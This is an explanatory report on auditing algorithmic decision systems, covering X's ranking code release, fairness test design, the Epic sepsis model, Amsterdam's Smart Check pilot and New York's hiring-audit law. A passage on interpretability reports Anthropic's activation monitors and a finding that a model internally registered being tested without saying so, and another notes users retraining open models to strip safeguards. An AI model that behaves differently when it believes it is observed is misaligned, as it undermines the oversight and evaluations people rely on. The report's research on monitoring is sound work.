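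On 13 August X published much more of its recommendation system, including its filters and the coefficients in live use. The published code grew to 10 to 15 times its earlier size, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. Outsiders can now run parts of it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the system gives new authors a bonus, penalises posts that attract negative reactions and is designed to keep the feed varied. Copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it.

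The probabilities in this example are invented:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of copying the link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.14 |
| Post B | 4% | 0.5% | 0.04 + 40 × 0.005 = 0.24 |

Post B wins although people are less likely to like it. Anyone with the coefficients can check this calculation, but the percentages come from a learned model called Phoenix. If Phoenix underestimates how likely people are to like posts in a minority language, those posts will rank too low even though the published formula is the same for every language. Researchers need Phoenix's weights and realistic user data to find such an error. News reports often call the coefficients "weights" too, so a headline about X publishing its "real weights" may refer only to the coefficients and not to the numbers inside Phoenix. X could hardly publish the training data, which would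 be a record of what millions of people read and clicked.

X also introduced a tool called "Under the Hood", which lets users download a file on how the ranking system has affected their posts and account. Pensler explains in *Auf GitHub* that users must have posted at least ten times in the past month to qualify. The tool may help authors more than the code does, but it excludes anyone who stopped posting because nobody saw their posts, and the file is in a format meant for programs. In late July X had not yet named an outside auditor to check the running system or explained the procedure, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026).

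### Why weights do not read as reasons

Even someone who has the weights may be unable to explain a decision. The benefits office's formula is an easy case, since it has only two weights. Anyone can turn it into a table of who gets investigated:

| House moves in two years | Missed appointments that lead to an investigation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 or more |
| 1 | 7 or more |
| 2 | 3 or more |
| 3 or more | None needed |

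A claimant can find her row in seconds and see exactly what the rule is, though she doesn't learn why the office thinks house moves matter.

A small decision tree is just as easy to follow. The questions in Rotterdam's 500 trees were equally simple, such as "Is your gender female?", but there could be as many as 4,500 of them. Each tree corrected the errors of the earlier ones, and the score combined all their results. Someone could read every question and still not know which answers most affected the score.

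A neural network, the type of model behind chatbots, turns its input into numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes the results through many more layers of the same kind. None of these steps is a question that a person can read. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody has written down what most of them mean. The introduction to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research site of the AI company Anthropic, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

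Researchers therefore study these networks by experiment. They might change one fact in the input, as the Rotterdam reporters did, or one of the intermediate numbers the network calculates, called activations, and see whether the output changes. This field is called interpretability, and its original goal was to work out a network's whole mechanism, piece by piece.

Two leading teams have moved away from that ambition. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools,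 though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main protection. Lindsey considers the work urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

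Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. The researchers needed to confirm their findings with other methods, and did, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. A company therefore could not simply give such a description as its reason for refusing someone a loan.

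The outlook may be better than these changes of direction suggest. Models used to seem hard to understand partly because single neurons, the units that produce activations, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the final layer of an early image model were understandable, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent of them are. Cammarata reports that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of weights.

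The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire also found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations made a language model's predictions only slightly worse. If so few activations matter at a time, explaining a single output becomes more realistic. But testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether this work applies to models whose design is secret. An affected person would also need to know which neurons changed her result, not just what each one responds to.

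### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one would do. Her main objection is that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as a benefits office's records.

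American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues built a model that predicts a new arrest for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

A readable model also makes it easier to prove the effect of mistakes in the records. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, whom COMPAS had rated high risk. He found a wrong answer in his questionnaire, but because the formula was secret he could not show how much it had affected his score. The claimant with the double-counted house move could work out the effect from the table in under a minute.

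Critics reply that readable models do much worse with images, sound and free text, where no input means anything by itself. A readable model for X-rays might miss more tumours, and most patients would prefer the more accurate diagnosis. The limit of readability is also unclear, because a formula with 315 inputs is technically simple but no claimant could use it.

Readability may also help people less than expected. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Readability does not prevent discrimination either. Amsterdam chose a type of model that lets experts plot the effect of each characteristic, but the model's first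 version was still biased against people with non-Western nationality.

For welfare checks, Rudin's argument still seems stronger, because giving up the complex models would lose so little accuracy. Braun and colleagues report that, by Rotterdam's own evaluation, its model was only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than picking people at random. Random checks in the city found violations in about 21 percent of cases, so if the improvement applied to that figure, 100 investigations would find about 32 violations instead of 21. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". An office that wants to use an unreadable model should first build a readable one and publish how many more wrong claims the unreadable one finds. If the difference is only a few cases a year, it is hard to justify decisions that nobody can explain.

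### What release can cost

Rotterdam's accident shows the privacy risk of releasing data. Removing names is not enough when each record has hundreds of fields. A former partner who knows someone's age, number of children and the date they moved house could probably find that person's row and then read what caseworkers had written about them. The reporters stored the data securely, with restricted access, and decided to delete them after publication. If the city had put the same page on its public website, nobody could have recovered the copies.

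Artificial records are safer to release, but analyzing them can produce different results. When the Rotterdam reporters compared men and women as they appeared in the data, the model flagged men slightly more often in the artificial records but women more often in the real ones. The test that changed only gender found a penalty for women in both. An office that publishes artificial records should therefore check whether the main results match those from the real records and report any differences.

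Weights can reveal personal data too. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers, just by generating text with it and checking the results. The benefits office's two weights could hardly reveal anything about one claimant, but the risk is greater with a model that has many more weights, particularly if its training data includes only a few people from some group, like the 52 young people in Rotterdam's data.

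Misuse is mainly a concern with powerful general-purpose models. As White and colleagues note, a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are public or see what people do with them. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. White and colleagues list disinformation, illegal content and security vulnerabilities among the risks. They also cite a review which concludes that the benefits of openness outweigh the drawbacks, but that conclusion concerns AI models in general and is weak evidence about a particular release. A fraud score cannot be used to write disinformation or attack computers. Its main misuse would be gaming by claimants, and an office can assess that risk input by input, as it would for a written rule.

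There are thus much stronger arguments for withholding training data than for withholding the weights of a benefit score. An office could publish the weights, the inference code, the cut-off and a set of artificial records, and let approved researchers work with the real records on its own computers. Journalists could then repeat most of the Rotterdam tests without relying on an official's mistake.

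## Designing tests that say something about decisions

A test that counts a system's mistakes needs both the system's output and the truth about each case, which the Rotterdam reporters did not have. Black-box access, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs without seeing the code or weights, is enough to get the output, so a city can test a score even if the supplier keeps the model secret.

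The order of the work matters because someone who looks at the results before choosing a measure can nearly always find one on which the system does well.

### A plan for the benefits office

The office might write this plan before anyone investigates a claim for the test:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the score wrongly flag people in group B more often than people in group A? |
| Population | All claims filed this year, on paper or online |
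| Measure | False positive rate, counting each claim once |
| Pass mark | The gap is below 5 percentage points, even at the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval |
| Sample | 630 claims from each group, drawn at random from flagged and unflagged claims alike |
| Truth | An investigator who cannot see the score decides whether the claim is correct. A second investigator repeats one case in ten. |
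| Report | All counts, the gap and its confidence interval, whether or not the score passes |
| Repeat | After every new version or cut-off, and at least once a year |

The population is the set of cases for which the answer should hold, and choosing it carelessly can make a test misleading. Suppose the office tests its score on old investigation files, half of which contain wrong claims. The score flags 40 percent of the wrong claims and 8.4 percent of the correct ones, the same rates as in real use. In every 1,000 files it flags 200 wrong claims and 42 correct ones, so its precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 83 percent. But only 5 percent of this year's claims are wrong, so the score's precision on them is 20 percent.

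An office should fix the pass mark before testing, because once it has seen a gap of four points it will find reasons to tolerate five. To choose the mark, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest looking at how unequal decisions were before the system was introduced. They add that outside auditors usually try to prove that a system is unfair, while an office testing its own system may prefer to try to prove that it is fair. The pass mark above puts the burden of proving fairness on the office. If the sample is too small, the confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) will be wide and the score will fail.

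### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how well the score sorts the office's 20,000 claims:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: how many flagged claims are wrong | 400 of 2,000 | 20% |
| Recall: how many wrong claims the score flags | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| False positive rate: how many correct claims the score flags | 1,600 of 19,000 | 8.4% |

Suppose that group A files 15,000 of the claims and group B files 5,000, and that 5 percent of each group's claims are wrong.

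| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 14,250 | 4,750 |
| Correct claims that the score flags | 1,030 | 570 |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 12.0% |

Someone with a correct claim is about two-thirds more likely to be investigated in group B than in group A. The overall rate of 8.4 percent hides this difference because most claims come from group A.

### How many claims to check

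The office never sees these full tables, so it has to estimate the gap from a sample. Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when none exists (the "5 percent level") and want an 80 percent chance of finding a gap of the expected size (80 percent "power"). If *a* and *b* are the two false positive rates, and the tester draws equally from both groups, the number of correct claims needed from each is

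*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With rates of 7.23 and 12 percent, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0671 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0477² ≈ 600

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many claims. Sampling each group separately also helps. A simple random sample of all claims would contain three people from group A for every one from group B, and the office would need about 50% more claims for the same power.

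Suppose the office finds 43 false flags among 600 correct claims in group A and 72 among 600 in group B. The gap is 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 8.2. The score fails because the true gap could well exceed 5 points, and it is very unlikely to be zero.

With only 100 correct claims from each group, the office would miss the gap about four times in five. It could then truthfully report "no statistically significant difference". To interpret that phrase, a reader needs to know how large a difference the test could have found. False alarms are also common. If the office compares 20 pairs of groups at the 5 percent level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the score treats everyone alike.

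### The claims nobody investigated

Nobody knows which claims are correct until someone investigates them. Since 5 percent are wrong, the office has to draw about 630 claims from each group to get 600 correct ones. It can't use the claims it already investigates instead, because those were all flagged by the score. Every correct claim among them is a false positive, so the measured false positive rate would be 100 percent.

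But 1,260 extra investigations are a lot for an office that manages 2,000 a year, and about 1,200 of the people involved would have done nothing wrong. The office can get by with fewer because it investigates everyone it flags. It already knows about the 1,600 false flags, and only needs to estimate how many of the 18,000 unflagged claims are correct. From its random check of 500 unflagged claims, it estimated that it had missed between 400 and 1,000 wrong ones. That range puts the false positive rate between 8.3 and 8.6 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes, but recall could be anywhere from 29 to 50 percent. If the office records group membership, it can calculate each group's false positive rate in the same way. It should mix the random claims in with the flagged ones, so that investigators do not search harder when they know a claim was flagged.

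In other fields, missing outcomes are harder to recover. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often cannot solve it. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' judgments in cases where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable where the experts are usually right, but investigators can also agree because they share a prejudice.

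*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions under which a tester can calculate error rates when only selected cases were checked. The first is that, among cases that look alike in the data, the choice of which to check did not depend on the true outcome. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. Both would fail if the benefits office used its past investigations, because investigators acted on tips that are not in the data and may never have checked some kinds of claim. A random sample is worth the extra effort because it satisfies both assumptions by design.

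The investigators' findings can also be wrong. Amsterdam admitted that its staff had to interpret what made an application "investigation-worthy". The second investigator in the plan lets the office measure how much these judgments vary. If the two investigators disagree on 10 percent of cases, a gap of one or two points between groups could come from their judgments rather than from the score.

### When every test succeeds

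A test can miss rare failures. Suppose the office runs 3,000 randomly chosen claims through the program that applies its eligibility rules, and a lawyer confirms every result. The program could still be wrong about some claims outside the sample.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one test succeeds is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

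(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/*n*, the 3,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 20,000 claims a year, up to 20 people could still get a wrong result. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which matters for small samples. After 20 clean tests, the exact bound is 13.9 percent, while the rule of three gives 15 percent.

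A good report states this bound instead of "no errors found". *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI, does so for a check that produced no false alarms on 20 components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent for the false-alarm rate, below the tolerance of 20 percent fixed beforehand, and adds that this limit is not guaranteed for other kinds of component.

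Clean test results are much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean tests can rule out a failure rate of 1 percent. But a clean run of 520 tests does little to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent, because it is 77 percent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower.

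The bound also applies to each group, but it depends on the number of tests for that group, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 150 of the 3,000 test claims came from people in temporary housing, the office has ruled out only failure rates above 2 percent for them.

The rule assumes that the tester draws the cases at random from those the system will process. Testing one claim 3,000 times proves nothing about the others. Even a random sample can easily miss unusual people. If five of the 20,000 claimants have no address, there is a 44 percent chance that none of them is among the 3,000. The office should also write some test claims by hand, such as one from a claimant with no address or one with savings of exactly €10,000. These can reveal faults that a random sample would probably miss, although they cannot show how often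 the program fails.

### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, the tester submits the same case twice with one fact changed, as the Rotterdam reporters did with gender. The office could take 1,000 real claims, add a missed appointment to each, and count how many then cross the cut-off. An advantage is that nobody has to investigate the claims. The two versions describe the same person, so the changed fact must be responsible for any difference in the score. If staff also judge the cases, two investigators may disagree for unrelated reasons, so the tester needs many pairs to separate the effect of the changed fact from chance.

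A paired test can miss a disparity when inputs are correlated. The benefits office's score does not use housing type, so switching a claimant from an ordinary flat to temporary housing changes nothing. A supplier could run this test on every claim and report a difference of zero. But the score counts moves, which people in temporary housing make more often, and according to the office's own figures, the score is wrong about them more often than about others.

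For example, Amsterdam deliberately left gender, nationality and age out of the inputs to Smart Check, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article republished from MIT Technology Review. The first model was still biased against people with non-Western nationality, but a paired test on nationality could not have found any difference because nationality was not an input.

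A tester can change several facts together, such as by giving the claimant in temporary housing the two extra moves that people in that situation usually have. This is closer to how people live, but it measures the combined effect of the changes, and someone has to decide which facts to include. Paired tests are best for finding out whether a system uses a fact, but the tester has to compare real people to learn whether a group fares worse.

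For that comparison, the tester needs to know who belongs to which group, but authorities often do not record ethnicity or disability. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that searches for bias without demographic data. The case was a risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used between 2012 and 2023 to choose students for checks. Its rules were simple and written by people, yet they contributed to indirect discrimination. Researchers can use such a tool to decide where to look, but they still need other information to establish who is affected.

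### Why fairness measures conflict

Groups A and B had the same base rate, the share of claims that are wrong. When base rates differ, a score usually cannot perform equally well for both groups on every measure. Take two other groups, C and D, with 10,000 claims each, and a score with a recall of 40 percent and a precision of 20 percent in both.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 500 | 1,000 |
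| Wrong claims that the score flags (40%) | 200 | 400 |
| All flagged claims, at 20% precision | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims that the score flags | 800 | 1,600 |
| All correct claims | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| False positive rate | 8.4% | 17.8% |

In both groups, one flagged claim in five is wrong, so a flag means the same thing. But a person with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group D. The office could raise the cut-off for group D until the false positive rates match, but it would then catch fewer of that group's wrong claims, and two people with the same score could be treated differently. Only equal base rates or an error-free score would remove the conflict.

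The best-known case is the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) confirms that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS's false positive rate is substantially higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants, but so is its precision, which its makers consider the more appropriate measure. The paper also found high false positive rates in nearly every group of defendants under 25, which a comparison by race alone would miss.

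Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure "will always" increase it on another. Mathematically, an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to measure the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. For the first model, this share was 17.68 percent among applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.70 percent among those with it, a ratio of about 1.3. But among people who did not warrant investigation, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag those without Dutch citizenship as those with it.

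The two ratios differ because of the base rates. The published percentages imply that about 60 percent of applicants without Dutch citizenship in these data, and 47 percent of those with it, had warranted investigation. The first group had proportionally fewer innocent people whom the model could wrongly flag, so its false positive share looked better. Using that share is defensible for a city that cares about the total burden on each community, but the false positive rate is the relevant figure for an applicant who has done nothing wrong. If caseworkers had been too quick to judge foreign applicants "investigation-worthy", bias also caused part of the difference in base rates.

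### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert, the results were:

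| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's recall was 33 percent. Its precision was 12 percent, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what the doctors already knew.

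Epic had reported an "area under the curve" between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Much of the gap came from how sepsis and its onset were defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its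 definition was not useful to hospitals or patients.

These results don't apply to hospitals that have upgraded to Epic's second version, which was released in 2022 and which each hospital can adjust to its own records. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to what Epic had reported, and the new version performed better than the old one in all four systems. But with the cut-off set for a recall of 60 percent, precision was only 13 to 26 percent. The cut-off needed to reach that recall ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's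 cut-off could miss many patients or get too many alerts. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own test.

The second study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the prediction would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. This problem is hard to avoid once a system is in use, but a hospital can avoid it entirely by comparing the model's scores with what happens to patients before showing any scores to doctors.

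The unit of counting can matter as much as the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. Precision fell from 14.5 to about 4 percent. A nurse who responds to every alert will see results closer to the second set of figures. The benefits office faces a similar choice if it scores the same person's claim every month.

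### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam tested more carefully than most authorities. It trained its model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the errors of its human caseworkers, which authorities rarely do before replacing caseworkers with a model. The first model wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch citizenship more often, while the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

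After the city adjusted the training data, the model looked fairer, and internal tests suggested it was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. The city then ran it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This pilot lasted from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register entry.

| | Before the pilot | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
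| Number of investigations | The city expected fewer | More |
| Finding applications that warranted investigation | Better than caseworkers | About the same as caseworkers |
| Gender | First model wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often | Wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often |
| Citizenship | Equal after the adjustment | Wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often |

The reason the results changed so much is unclear. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, a relative difference of 22 percent. If there were no real difference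 between men and women, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 8 percent of such pilots. The city's decision to stop does not depend on whether chance was responsible, because the model also created more work without finding more errors.

The Pulitzer Center's article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model in the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relied on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. A better pilot would have randomly assigned applications to the model or a caseworker and had the same investigators check both sets without knowing which applications had gone to the model.

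Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. The alderman responsible stopped the pilot after the city had spent roughly €500,000 on the system and €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although it had tested them and found them biased too. A model that fails a test is not necessarily worse than the process it would replace, and an office can only tell if it has tested both.

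*Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use. It still states that the model can judge which applications to investigate "better than a staff member" and treats most groups more equally than the old process. Both statements are based on tests from before the pilot, and the entry does not give the pilot's results.

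### Reasons, rare failures and changed conditions

Tests are the best way to measure rates and differences between groups, but they rarely explain them. The benefits office's score might wrongly flag group B more often because its members move more, or because the address register records their moves twice. The office would have to abandon or change the score in the first case and correct the register in the second. The test results don't show which of the 1,600 false flags involve double-counted moves, but a clerk can find out whether the register is at fault by comparing 50 of them with tenancy agreements.

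The office depends largely on the people affected to find failures too rare to appear in a sample. Three successful objections from claimants without an address are stronger evidence of a problem than 3,000 clean tests are against one. The office will notice the pattern only if it records why each objection succeeded, not just how many did.

A test result also becomes outdated when conditions change. If the city closes a housing block in June and moves 400 families, each family will have one more house move on record, and many will cross the cut-off although neither the scoring method nor their honesty has changed. The false positive rate measured in January then no longer applies. A full test every month would be too expensive, but the office can count each week how many people the score flags in each group, which requires no investigations. It can then draw a new sample when the count rises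 suddenly.

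## Independent audits and the access they need

When a benefits office tests its own decision system, it chooses the claims, employs the investigators and writes the report, even if it follows a careful test plan. An independent auditor examines the system against stated criteria and may reach a conclusion the office does not like. Whether auditors reach such conclusions depends a good deal on who pays them and what they can see.

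### Who audits, and who pays

| Auditor | Who pays | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The organisation itself | Potentially everything | Managers can shelve the findings |
| Commercial firm | Usually the audited organisation | Whatever the contract grants | The client decides whether to hire the firm again |
| Regulator or public audit office | The public | Whatever the law lets it demand | Few specialists for many systems |
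| Academic researchers | Universities and research funders | Public material, or a partner's data | The partner can withdraw the data |
| Journalists | Readers and foundations | Records requests, leaks, test cases | They can cover only a few systems |

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that internal auditors have a conflict of interest, while outside auditors may not get the data they need. University of Michigan researchers largely avoided both problems when they tested Epic's sepsis model, because their hospitals used the model and held the patients' records.

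The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a second team might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of pay. But a city could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a fund and letting its ombudsman choose the auditor.

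### What each kind of access can settle

White-box access gives an auditor everything black-box access does, plus the code, the weights or both. Auditors may also get access to training data, design memos, case files and staff. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call access to such contextual information "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Question about the benefits office | Black-box | White-box | Records and staff |
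|---|---|---|---|
| Would one more missed appointment change this result? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the program contain a rule that hardly ever applies? | Only if a test case triggers it | Yes, if the code is readable | Only if someone mentions it |
| Why does the score count house moves? | No | No | Yes |
| How often does it flag correct claims? | No | No | Yes, from investigators' findings |
| Do investigators ever overrule the score? | No | No | Yes |

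Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit because, without further assumptions, passing every test does not guarantee how a system will behave on untested inputs.

The benefits office's score shows how much depends on those assumptions. An auditor who knows that the score is a weighted sum of two inputs can find both weights with two queries, one for each input. But if the program also adds 0.3 for addresses in one of the city's 400 postcodes, 100 test claims from randomly chosen postcodes would have a 78 percent chance of missing that postcode, while anyone reading the code would see the extra line.

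Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, but white-box access still speeds up the search for failures. An auditor can calculate how much a slight change to each input would change the output, and use this to move step by step towards a failure instead of guessing. She can also test components separately. Without access to the components, an auditor who finds that a chatbot for claimants never gives an offensive answer can't tell whether the model is harmless or a filter is blocking its offensive answers.

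Internal access can also support negative findings, such as that a chatbot does not adapt its answers to a user's politics. Without internal access, an auditor can only collect examples of the chatbot's answers. If she can inspect the model's activations and finds no trace of the user's politics, she has stronger evidence, though methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

Most of this research concerns chatbots and image models, and the case for white-box access is weaker for a simple score. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because it exposes fewer trade secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' objection to auditors stopping there. For a benefits score, an auditor who can make only one further request should probably ask for the case files rather than the weights, because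 the weights cannot show whether a flagged claim was correct.

Staff can explain what the files leave out. Kim and colleagues wrote interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, and tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They say there is only early evidence that the method works. In the benefits office, an auditor might ask investigators what they do when the score and the file disagree, and then compare their answers with closed cases.

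### Access without leaks

Suppliers object that an auditor could leak a model to competitors or attackers. Casper and colleagues reply that the model's weights can stay on the supplier's computers. The auditor can send tests through a remote interface that runs them on the real model but doesn't let her copy it. She can first develop the tests on a mock version. For fuller access, she can work in a secure room at the supplier's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential accounts.

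These precedents answer much of the objection, but in a secure room the supplier can watch which files the auditor opens, and a broad confidentiality agreement can stop her from publishing what she finds. The contract should protect the code and personal data but let her publish her conclusions, methods and the level of access she had, without the supplier's approval.

A city could also grant access in stages. The auditor would start with queries and error counts, move on to case files if the error rates for two groups differ too much, and see the code and weights if the files do not explain the gap. A rare fault, such as the postcode rule, may produce no gap at the first stage, so the auditor would never reach the code. The city can reduce this risk by opening the code of a few randomly chosen systems to the auditor every year, regardless of the first results.

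### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision systems. An employer in the city may use a covered tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates that it is using the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

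The summary must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It need not cover age or disability. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

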